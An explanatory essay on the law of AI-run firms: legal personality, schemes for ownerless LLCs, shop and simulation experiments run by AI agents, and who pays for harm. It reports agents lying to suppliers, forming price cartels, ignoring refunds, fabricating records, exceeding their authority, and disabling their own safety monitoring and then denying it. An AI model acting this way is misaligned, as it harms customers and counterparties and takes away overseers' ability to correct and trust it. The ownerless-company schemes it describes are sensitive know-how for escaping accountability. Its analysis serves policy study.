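# Governing firms run by AI: liability, shutdown and registration

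## What is an AI-run firm, and does the law already allow one?

An AI-run firm is an organisation in which AI agents make the business decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions without routine human supervision. Company law developed for firms with human owners and managers, and it controls firms largely by putting pressure on those people. Governing an AI-run firm means working out what to do when it has few or no such people.

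Suppose an AI agent runs a small business that checks invoices for other companies. The agent wrote the software and sells it for $40 a month. It also answers complaints, rents computing time from a cloud provider, pays a freelance designer and agrees contracts with customers. The founder put in $5,000 and occasionally checks the bank balance. A faulty update then leads 200 customers to pay bills they have already paid, and they lose $300,000 in total. They want the money back, and their lawyers will first ask who the customers were dealing with.

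### The company around the software

In law, they were not dealing with the agent, because owing a debt requires legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it, but no AI system does yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper proposing legal infrastructure for autonomous systems. The House of Lords settled the question for English companies in 1897, when it held in Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd that a registered company is a legal person separate from its owners. American statutes give the same standing to the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form whose owners arrange its affairs largely by contract. Delaware's statute, quoted in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, makes each LLC "a separate legal entity". If the founder has formed an LLC, the LLC owns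 the bank account and the software, is party to the contracts and owes the debts.

Limited liability follows from that separation. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a company's debts are its own, and nobody has to pay them "solely by reason of being a member or acting as a manager". If the invoice firm owes its customers more than the $9,000 it has in the bank, they share the $9,000 and the founder loses only her stake. But a founder who personally lied to customers can still face a claim for the lie, because that claim doesn't rest "solely" on her role in the company.

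Courts can also set limited liability aside and make the owners pay the firm's debts. This is called veil piercing, and judges typically do it because the owners used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own. The remedy is uncertain. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality and AI, observes that company law already struggles with the moral hazards of limited liability, which can lead owners to take risks at other people's expense.

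The terms "AI agent" and "registered agent" use the word "agent" in different senses. In law, an agent is a person, human or corporate, who acts on another's behalf, as when a sales manager's signature binds her employer. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it is not an agent in this sense, and the law generally treats it as a tool through which the company itself acts. A registered agent is a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. Every Delaware LLC must have one, although a company with an office there may fill the role itself. If the registered agent resigns and the company names no successor within 30 days, the company's certificate of formation lapses and plaintiffs can serve their papers on the Secretary of State. Plaintiffs can therefore always sue the invoice firm, but it may not answer the summons, and a defendant that does not answer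 can lose by default.

### How much the AI decides

Firms differ in how much they leave to AI. In firms that leave the least to it, the AI only gives advice, and people make the decisions. For example, a founder might ask the agent what price to charge, then set the price. Large companies are already trying this, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) mentions International Holding Company, an Emirati firm with an AI observer on its board.

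A founder can go further and let the AI decide, subject to human approval. For example, the agent drafts each contract and the founder clicks to approve it. This is a borderline case of an AI-run firm, because she might review each contract carefully or, if she approves four hundred a day, not really read them.

In an AI-run firm, such as the invoice firm, the AI makes the decisions and a human owner only funds the business. Delaware's 2026 draft bill would create a legal form for such businesses, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with a single member responsible for keeping it adequately capitalised, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

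In the most extreme case, the firm has no human owner. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter whose software gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and collects payment. If the record of who owned it disappeared, nothing would make the newsletter stop.

Delaware law treats these arrangements differently depending on the kind of company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of one or more directors manages a corporation's business or directs its management, and each director must be "a natural person", meaning a human. The corporation's charter may give the board's powers to someone else, but only to another "person or persons". An AI agent can therefore choose a corporation's suppliers and set its prices, as long as at least one human above it has a duty to direct the business. That human has some reason to pay attention, because the statute protects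 directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care, but does not mention software. A director who approves whatever the agent proposes probably has a weaker defense than one who approves whatever a lawyer's memo recommends.

An LLC needs no board. Its members manage it unless their operating agreement, the contract that governs the company's affairs, provides otherwise. Delaware law also lets members and managers delegate all their powers to "other persons", and they can make the delegation irrevocable. The statutory definition of a person includes trusts, estates and foreign governments but does not mention software, so an AI agent probably cannot hold the title of manager.

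The agent hardly needs the title. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that an operating agreement can attach legal consequences to a program's output. Businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. The founder can likewise use an operating agreement to have her LLC buy, sell and hire as the agent determines, without taking part in those decisions herself. She keeps the power to rewrite the agreement. As a matter of internal governance, the invoice firm looks lawful today.

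### A company with no owner

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that the founder could leave for good. He sets out the method in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular autonomous system determines.
3. She transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the system depends on.
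4. She withdraws, and the company has no members.

The remaining company can own a house or file a lawsuit, and its only internal authority is a document that leaves decisions to a program. The program doesn't have to be sophisticated. Bayern's examples include an online broker of cloud computing, which might have a lawyer on retainer from the start to answer lawsuits.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary. The withdrawal is harder because LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members left. The uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws allows 90 consecutive days without a member, and New York allows 180. Bayern reads both limits as default rules that the operating agreement may replace, and New York's statute expressly allows "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

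Delaware law looks less open to an LLC without members. Under its LLC Act, a company dissolves when it has no members, unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set by the agreement. The agreement could set a period of two hundred years, but the exception would still require a new member to join. A judge could well conclude that a company that never meant to admit one had dissolved when its founder left.

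Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, doubts that courts in any state would accept Bayern's argument. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also argues more broadly that legislatures never meant to let machines control companies and that judges would find the result absurd.

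Bayern answers that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that it cannot override a separate section providing for companies without members. This limited argument seems right. He also cites Virginia, where an LLC may start with no members and has no default deadline for finding one. This example supports him less, because such provisions serve "shelf" companies, which sit empty until somebody wants to use them, and Bayern concedes that an operating business is different.

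He is more persuasive on how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It is unclear who has wronged them, or whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money. The longer the company trades, the more transactions a judge would have to undo. Delaware's statute adds another difficulty. Its section on judicial dissolution lets the court act on an application "by or for a member or manager", and a company with neither has nobody to apply. Bayern accepts that an ownerless company would still be open to regulation, lawsuits and dissolution by the state.

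The dispute over the last member may matter less than it appears, because Bayern describes ways to avoid it. A founder can form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each LLC still has a member, because Delaware counts an LLC as a person for this purpose. Corporation law stops shares held in such a circle from voting, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

Alternatively, a company can keep human members but give them no power. Bayern imagines one with 1,000 scattered members, each paid a nominal sum to join, whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Twenty are paid a little more to promise always to vote no, which blocks every change. Delaware's statute allows an agreement to deny members any vote and to require an outsider's consent for amendments. A less scrupulous founder could list a member who doesn't exist. Any of these schemes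 would need only one permissive state, because American courts leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

The ownerless company in its pure form is therefore legally doubtful, but a near equivalent would be hard to prevent. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the rationale for these laws, but they may not cover Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the software only controls it. Wyoming, by contrast, has since 2021 allowed a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group governed through programs on a blockchain, to form as an LLC.

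Most founders would not walk away from a profitable company, and Fagan notes that owners today typically identify themselves and take their profits. But he worries that an ownerless service that pays no tax could undercut competitors that do. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people might renounce their AI systems on paper while continuing to enjoy their services. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, expects companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human-run ones. These are arguments about incentives, since neither Fagan nor LoPucki offers a count of such companies. They do suggest that the people most eager to use Bayern's method would include some who want to avoid tax or commit crimes.

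Bayern's reading of the statutes has led other scholars to opposite conclusions. Gervais and Nay (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*, that the legal system is readier for AI agents than many people believe. In a companion piece for general readers, they explained that the LLC laws of several US states do not require a human to oversee a company's operations, and that in some states a company can have no human owner, for instance after all the partners have died. They acknowledged that legislators were probably not thinking of AI, but they saw the gap as an opportunity because they thought giving an AI system a legal form would give courts and regulators a defined target. Nay also founded Norm AI, which announced Delaware's draft bill jointly with the state.

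LoPucki drew the opposite lesson, that a company increases the damage an algorithm can do by giving it an identity, access to ordinary commerce and a shield against regulators. The two views are closer than they seem, because a company is a useful target for legal action only if it has assets worth pursuing or if someone can find and control whoever or whatever runs it. Existing LLC law guarantees neither.

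### Why ordinary deterrents need people

A director who orders a fraud can go to prison, a reckless manager can lose their job, and a bookkeeper who hopes for another job has a reason not to falsify the accounts. These deterrents don't work on an AI agent, because it has no liberty or career to lose. Its operator can delete it, but that threat deters only a system built to avoid deletion, and building such a system would be a bad idea. Fraud is also harder to prove because it requires human intent, and Bayern leaves open whether software-controlled companies would make fraud too difficult to police.

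A court can still take an AI-run firm's money, and an agent that pursues profit may well treat an expected fine as a cost, so LoPucki goes too far in calling such entities "harder to catch and impossible to punish". But the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds the firm's assets. The invoice firm has $9,000 to lose whether it does $10,000 of damage or $10 million. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay what it may owe. Human-run companies can be judgment-proof too, but the people inside them still have their own liberty and reputations at stake.

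Some scholars would ban AI-run firms outright. Most other proposals fall into three groups. Liability rules determine who pays for harm and are meant to give a solvent human or company a reason to take care. Shutdown powers let someone halt the agent or the firm when the threat of liability does not restrain it. Registration records that the firm exists and who is behind it, which American states often cannot find out at present. According to LoPucki, most states sell anonymous companies and cannot tell which of the companies they charter have a human in control.

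## How well do AI agents run businesses, and how do they fail?

Most public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. The company puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated shops and publishes what they do. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Backlund complains that too few people measure what AI can do, while Petersson describes a vision of automating every part of an organisation. The founders therefore have some interest in their agents doing well, but their reports describe many embarrassing failures, which is a reason to take the reports seriously.

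### The office shop of 2025

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

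The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It lost the most money by buying a batch of metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and selling them for less than it had paid. Staff also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced that it would end them, but it brought them back within days.

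A second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a web browser, customer-management software and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The business grew to include machines in three cities, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedure, because Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, which Anthropic made chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which is a problem for any plan to have one AI agent supervise another.

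Friendly colleagues were also an easy test. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a similar pair of agents with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that the business was ruined. The models behind all these results are now several generations old.

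### A simulated year

Simulations allow longer tests and fairer comparisons. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves stock, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. An agent is eliminated if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, its score is its bank balance after a simulated year.

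Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, ahead of its main rivals. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. That is still only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would make.

Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $11,182 for its predecessor, Opus 5. Price may matter more to owners than these differences in earnings. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, earned 93% of Astra's score and cost $104 in model fees for the year. At that price, even a mediocre agent can be worth having. Anthropic made the same point after the first office shop, saying that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect but does have to compete with people on cost.

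### Real shops and start-ups in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that sells books, candles and art prints. An AI agent named Luna manages the store. The lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to turn a profit. Luna picked the merchandise, designed the logo and hired two people after about 20 video interviews with its camera off. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna had trouble with permits, failed to schedule anyone for the opening and had to find a worker at the last minute.

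The shop makes sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Five months' rent was $37,500, so if the rent comes out of that account, it accounts for nearly all of the decline, and Luna roughly broke even on everything else. Many human shopkeepers do worse in their first six months, but Luna had an unusual advantage because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

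The lab also gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café's first two weeks, which is too short a time to judge whether it can cover its costs.

In the newest test, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had no human help. On November 30, 2026, three of the strongest public models each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. They were not allowed to send unsolicited sales messages.

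All fifteen lost money. The results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page add up to twelve sales and a combined loss of $2,742 from the $15,000 at stake:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. The ranking therefore mostly reflects caution. Very few new businesses of any kind make a profit in 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence of whether these would have survived a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) separately tested six models on real office tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

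All of this is thin evidence about an economy with many AI-run firms. The oldest of these shops opened in 2025, so nobody has watched one for several years, through a recession or a change of owner. They are also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the lab had installed seven real vending machines by that month. Each real business also had a solvent company behind it that was paying close attention, which an ownerless firm of the kind Bayern describes would lack. The best evidence of how AI-run firms treat one another, including some of the worst behaviour, comes from the Arena, a version of the vending simulation in which a few agents run machines at the same location.

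### Losses and broken promises

A firm's trading losses fall first on its owner, so the law does not particularly need to address mistakes like Claudius selling metal cubes too cheaply. The losses matter to other people because they use up the money that would pay a claim. Liability rules matter more directly when an agent makes money by shifting a loss onto somebody else, as the simulated agents often did.

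In a July 2026 Arena competition, Claude Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. This supports the case for liability and is mildly encouraging, because an agent that ignores customers when it sees no penalty might pay them if it expected one.

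Its record on price-fixing is less encouraging. The agents could email each other under pseudonyms, and they soon began to coordinate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price and then selling below it. Opus 5 broke eleven truces. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, but nothing in the simulation enforced the law, and it later moved towards similar schemes.

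The agents also took advantage of suppliers. In September's tests, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it falsely claimed to have a discount that its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never been charged for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it invented the number, so these false claims were not memory errors.

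These results may not apply to real firms, because the suppliers and customers were simulated and the instructions told each agent that only its bank balance counted. A sensible owner would write better instructions, although a greedy one might not. An agent can also do well without cheating. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs says it never lied. If honest agents can earn as much as dishonest ones, a rule that makes owners pay when their agents deceive people need not reduce their profits much, provided owners can tell whether their agents are honest.

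### Acting without authority

Claudius gave some harmless early examples of an agent exceeding its powers. After an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius and its AI chief executive were also ready to agree to a fixed price for a large quantity of January onions, until somebody told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. A customer also convinced Claudius that a man named Mihir had won an election to run the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

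Damages would be a clumsy response to these failures. It helped that a person noticed in time and could intervene. Anthropic had deliberately given Claudius no means of making payments, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) explains that software at Andon Market continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab's staff when Luna breaks a rule. These arrangements work because somebody is there to respond. The owner of the invoice-checking firm looks at the bank balance only now and then, and so would not have learned about the onions until January.

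More serious cases have come from outside the business experiments. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Later that month the company disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases and that one agent had falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The owner of a small AI-run firm is likely to have far less expertise and staff than OpenAI, so a power to halt an agent can't rest entirely on monitoring the agent can access.

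### False and missing records

Luna's first dismissal of an employee shows a quieter failure. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened, then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and nothing happened for months, until Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for its policies. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", so an inspector who read only the log would have concluded that the shop had opened normally.

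Other agents have recorded things that never happened. For a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After it had insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. In September's simulation, Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote into its notes a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports similar behaviour outside shops, quoting OpenAI's own safety documentation, which describes cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

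An auditor therefore needs records that the agent did not write and cannot edit, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices and the raw logs of its conversations. Andon Labs discovered from conversation logs that Luna had forgotten its policy.

Registration is also difficult because the model running an agent can change. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 around the opening, on Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal and on Fable 5 in July. An April register entry for "an AI agent named Luna" would have stayed accurate all summer, but a regulator would have learned very little from it about what was running the shop. The change matters because models from the same company can behave very differently. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

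Sometimes the missing record is a report to the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A duty to report incidents promptly would have helped Australia more than a register of companies, because OpenAI was already easy to identify.

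## Who should pay when an AI-run firm causes harm?

Suppose an AI-run firm leases an old cold store beside a row of houses and rents out space in it for frozen food. The firm's agent controls the refrigeration. One hot night the agent wrongly concludes that a pressure alarm is faulty and silences it to keep the compressors running. A pipe bursts, and ammonia drifts across the street and injures dozens of residents, including a nurse asleep in her flat. The injuries and damage to homes come to $50 million.

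The nurse is a bystander, meaning a person harmed by a firm she never chose to deal with. The food companies that rent space in the cold store are counterparties, and they could have asked about the firm's finances or insurance before they signed. The nurse had no such chance, so she depends on whatever the law required of the firm before the harm occurred.

She has four possible defendants: the firm, the founder who owns it, the automation contractor that set up the agent and connected it to the valves, and the AI company that developed the underlying model. One party can fill several of these roles, as when the founder of the invoice-checking firm deployed her own agent.

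### The firm and its owner

If a human night manager had silenced the alarm, the nurse could have relied on vicarious liability, the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. She would have had to prove that the manager was careless and that his carelessness caused her injuries, but not that anyone above him did anything wrong. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so the rule does not strictly apply. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should reach the same result, because nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software. This seems right, since otherwise the firm could reduce its liability by replacing the night manager with an AI agent.

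The nurse could also sue the firm for its own negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. She would have to show what a reasonable operator would have done differently, such as putting the alarm beyond the agent's control. That is feasible for refrigeration, which engineers have understood for a century, but it would be harder for a kind of business that no human has ever run.

Under strict liability the nurse would need to prove only that the firm's activity caused the harm, not why the agent distrusted the alarm. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), note that several scholars would extend it in some cases to whoever an AI agent acts for. In negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when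 deciding whether to open a cold store next to houses. Under strict liability it would have to include their cost in that decision. The drawback is that careful firms pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

The founder is much safer. Limited liability protects her unless she committed a wrong herself or a court pierces the corporate veil. Judges may consider whether she gave the firm far too little money for the risks it ran, but they rarely pierce the veil for that reason alone. The rules therefore reward inattention. The nurse can sue the founder personally if the founder told the agent to ignore nuisance alarms, but has much less to accuse her of if the founder hasn't looked at the agent since March.

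*How to Count AIs* defends limited liability for algorithmic corporations (A-corps), a proposed type of company that humans would own and AIs would run. It argues that making an owner pay for harm she could not practicably have prevented deters nothing and may be unfair. It also argues that limited liability would encourage people to put their AI agents inside identifiable companies instead of releasing them anonymously. The first argument is weaker, because an owner who can't supervise everything the firm does still decides whether to open it and how much money to put into it, and liability can influence both decisions. The paper accepts that experience may show that owners should pay more often.

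### The contractor and the model's developer

The nurse would accuse the contractor that deployed the agent of negligently configuring or supervising it. The contractor would probably reply that nobody could have predicted the agent would distrust this particular alarm. *Law at the Speed of AI* has a good answer, which is that the legal test is whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. Published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so a deployer should expect unpredictability as part of the risk. OpenAI's 19 published incidents make it hard for any contractor to claim ignorance of that risk.

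The nurse would still have to prove that a reasonable contractor would have acted differently, since a contractor can foresee a risk without being careless about it. But liability would give the contractor a useful incentive to be careful, because the contractor decides what the agent can access. The contractor could ask the cold-storage firm to promise to reimburse it for any damages, but that promise would be worth little if the firm had no money.

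The natural claim against the model's developer is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products. For design defects, Ayres and Balkin point to the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The nurse would need to show that a feasible change to the model would have prevented the leak and that the contractor's setup wasn't the real cause. She might also have to argue that the model is a product, since American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as one.

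Developers are attractive defendants because they have money and can correct a fault for thousands of firms at once. But they cannot see everything their customers connect a model to. A developer that had to pay for every accident would charge careful customers for the mistakes of reckless ones, or refuse to serve risky industries. It makes more sense for the developer to pay for faults in the model itself, and for the firm and the contractor to pay for giving the model control of the valves.

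### Why a poor firm takes too little care

Suppose the residents sue the firm and win, but it has assets of only $5 million, so they recover a tenth of what they are owed. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a theoretical model of accidents to study defendants who cannot pay everything they owe. The shortfall hurts the victims, and the prospect of a shortfall also makes the accident more likely.

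Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cause $50 million in harm. For $600,000 a year, it could install an independent shut-off system and keep an engineer on call, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $1 million a year to $250,000. The precaution is worth taking because this $750,000 reduction is more than the $600,000 it costs.

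The firm, however, can lose no more than its $5 million, so its own expected loss falls only from $100,000 to $25,000. A risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about averages, will not spend $600,000 to save $75,000. The table shows how this calculation changes depending on who bears the loss, assuming that the firm is strictly liable. In the fourth row, the founder, who has $3 million of her own, is also personally liable.

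| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Worth $600,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | Yes |
| Firm with $5m | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | No |
| Firm with $40m | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | Breaks even |
| Firm with $5m and founder with $3m | $160,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | No |
| Fully insured firm, premium follows the risk | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | Yes |
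| Fully insured firm, same premium either way | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | No |

A negligence rule would change how much money a firm must have before the precaution is worth buying, but the firm with $5 million would still skip it. If courts always recognised reasonable care, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing. The precaution would then remove its entire 2% risk of liability, so it would be worth buying for any firm with more than $30 million.

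A firm with $5 million can pay only 10% of a $50 million judgment, so the other 90% gives it no financial reason to be careful. Human managers make this calculation too, but they may also worry about harming the neighbours. An agent told to maximise a bank balance, like the one that ignored refund emails in the vending simulation, might stick more closely to the calculation.

### Capital, insurance and the owner's money

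One remedy is to require the firm to hold more capital. With $40 million at stake, the cold-storage firm would break even on the precaution, and with any more it would be better off taking it. But $40 million would still leave the residents $10 million short after a leak. If the founder could earn two percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, setting it aside would also cost her $800,000 a year, more than the precaution itself.

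Most founders don't have $40 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that minimum asset requirements can keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. A single minimum also wouldn't suit every AI-run firm. The cold store might need $40 million, but the invoice firm started with $5,000 and cannot poison anyone. The money also has to stay in the firm, even though the owner may want to withdraw it and the agent may lose it in trading. Delaware's draft bill relies mainly on a capital rule, while Argentina's bills include an insurance clause.

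Insurance can cover the full $50 million without requiring anyone to set that much aside. But the firm won't buy it voluntarily, because a fair premium without the precaution would be $1 million a year and the firm's own expected loss is only $100,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the developers of the most advanced AI, therefore concludes that insurance has to be compulsory for firms that cannot pay. The premium makes the firm pay now for a future loss that it could otherwise mostly escape. The paper also cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect and show that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Pollution is a reasonable comparison for the ammonia leak, but a weaker one for an agent that may behave differently after its next update.

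Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen firms' incentives to take care when insurers can observe that care, and to weaken them when insurers can't. In the last row of the table, the premium is $1 million whether or not the firm takes the precaution, so the precaution saves the firm nothing, compared with $75,000 for an uninsured firm. An inspector can check that the shut-off system exists, but it is much harder to check that the agent won't tamper with it.

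*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law for AI agents, likewise points out that insurance settles who pays but not who was responsible. It warns that insurance could create moral hazard unless liability depends partly on whether someone has verified the limits on the agent. It also notes that Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB are already introducing AI liability products. A market therefore exists, but a small AI-run firm may not be able to buy $50 million of cover at a sensible price.

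Insurers price most risks from past claims, and AI-run firms have hardly any. Fifty cold stores like this one would together have about one leak a year without the precaution and one every four years with it, so insurers would need a long time to learn from claims alone how much the precaution helps. By then the firms would have changed models several times, since Andon Market's agent used three in about four months. Losses may also arrive together, because a fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers would find that much harder to absorb than independent accidents, which they can spread across their customers.

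*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses based on an agent's observed behaviour, where it works and how much its customers could lose. This would help with new models, whose behaviour can be studied before there are any claims. But a business that charges $40 a month for its software cannot afford a long audit. Insurers might offer such firms a standard policy with low limits and many exclusions, which would be enough for most invoice errors but not for an ammonia leak that spreads through a street.

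An owner's guarantee costs less to set up. The founder promises to pay the firm's debts up to a fixed sum, so she knows exactly how much she is risking. Banks often require such a guarantee before they lend to a small company, but bystanders can't ask for one in advance, so a statute would have to require it. The guarantee's value depends on the founder's finances, which may be worse by the time of the accident, and a company with no owner has nobody to give one.

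In the example, unlimited owner liability would achieve little. Exposing the founder's $3 million would raise the saving from the precaution to $120,000, still far below its cost. She might take the precaution anyway for fear of losing her home, since few people are risk-neutral about bankruptcy. But that fear might equally lead her not to start the business, or to put her assets in someone else's name. The rule is even harsher on small investors with no control, a problem that has already come up for DAO token holders.

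Of these remedies, only insurance could plausibly cover a $50 million injury claim against a small firm. A modest capital requirement or a guarantee may cover ordinary debts, such as refunds, at much lower cost.

### The problem of intent

Some rules, unlike those the nurse has relied on so far, require proof of what someone was thinking. Fraud generally requires a knowing or reckless falsehood, and damages for copyright infringement rise if the infringement was willful. Suppose a fire inspector emailed the cold store a week before the leak to ask whether anyone had tested the alarm. The agent answered yes, although the maintenance log it had open showed no test, and the founder never saw the email. A human manager who sent that reply would have lied, and the law would often treat the lie as the company's. Because no human lied here, the firm might escape liability under a rule that it would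 plainly have broken with a person in charge.

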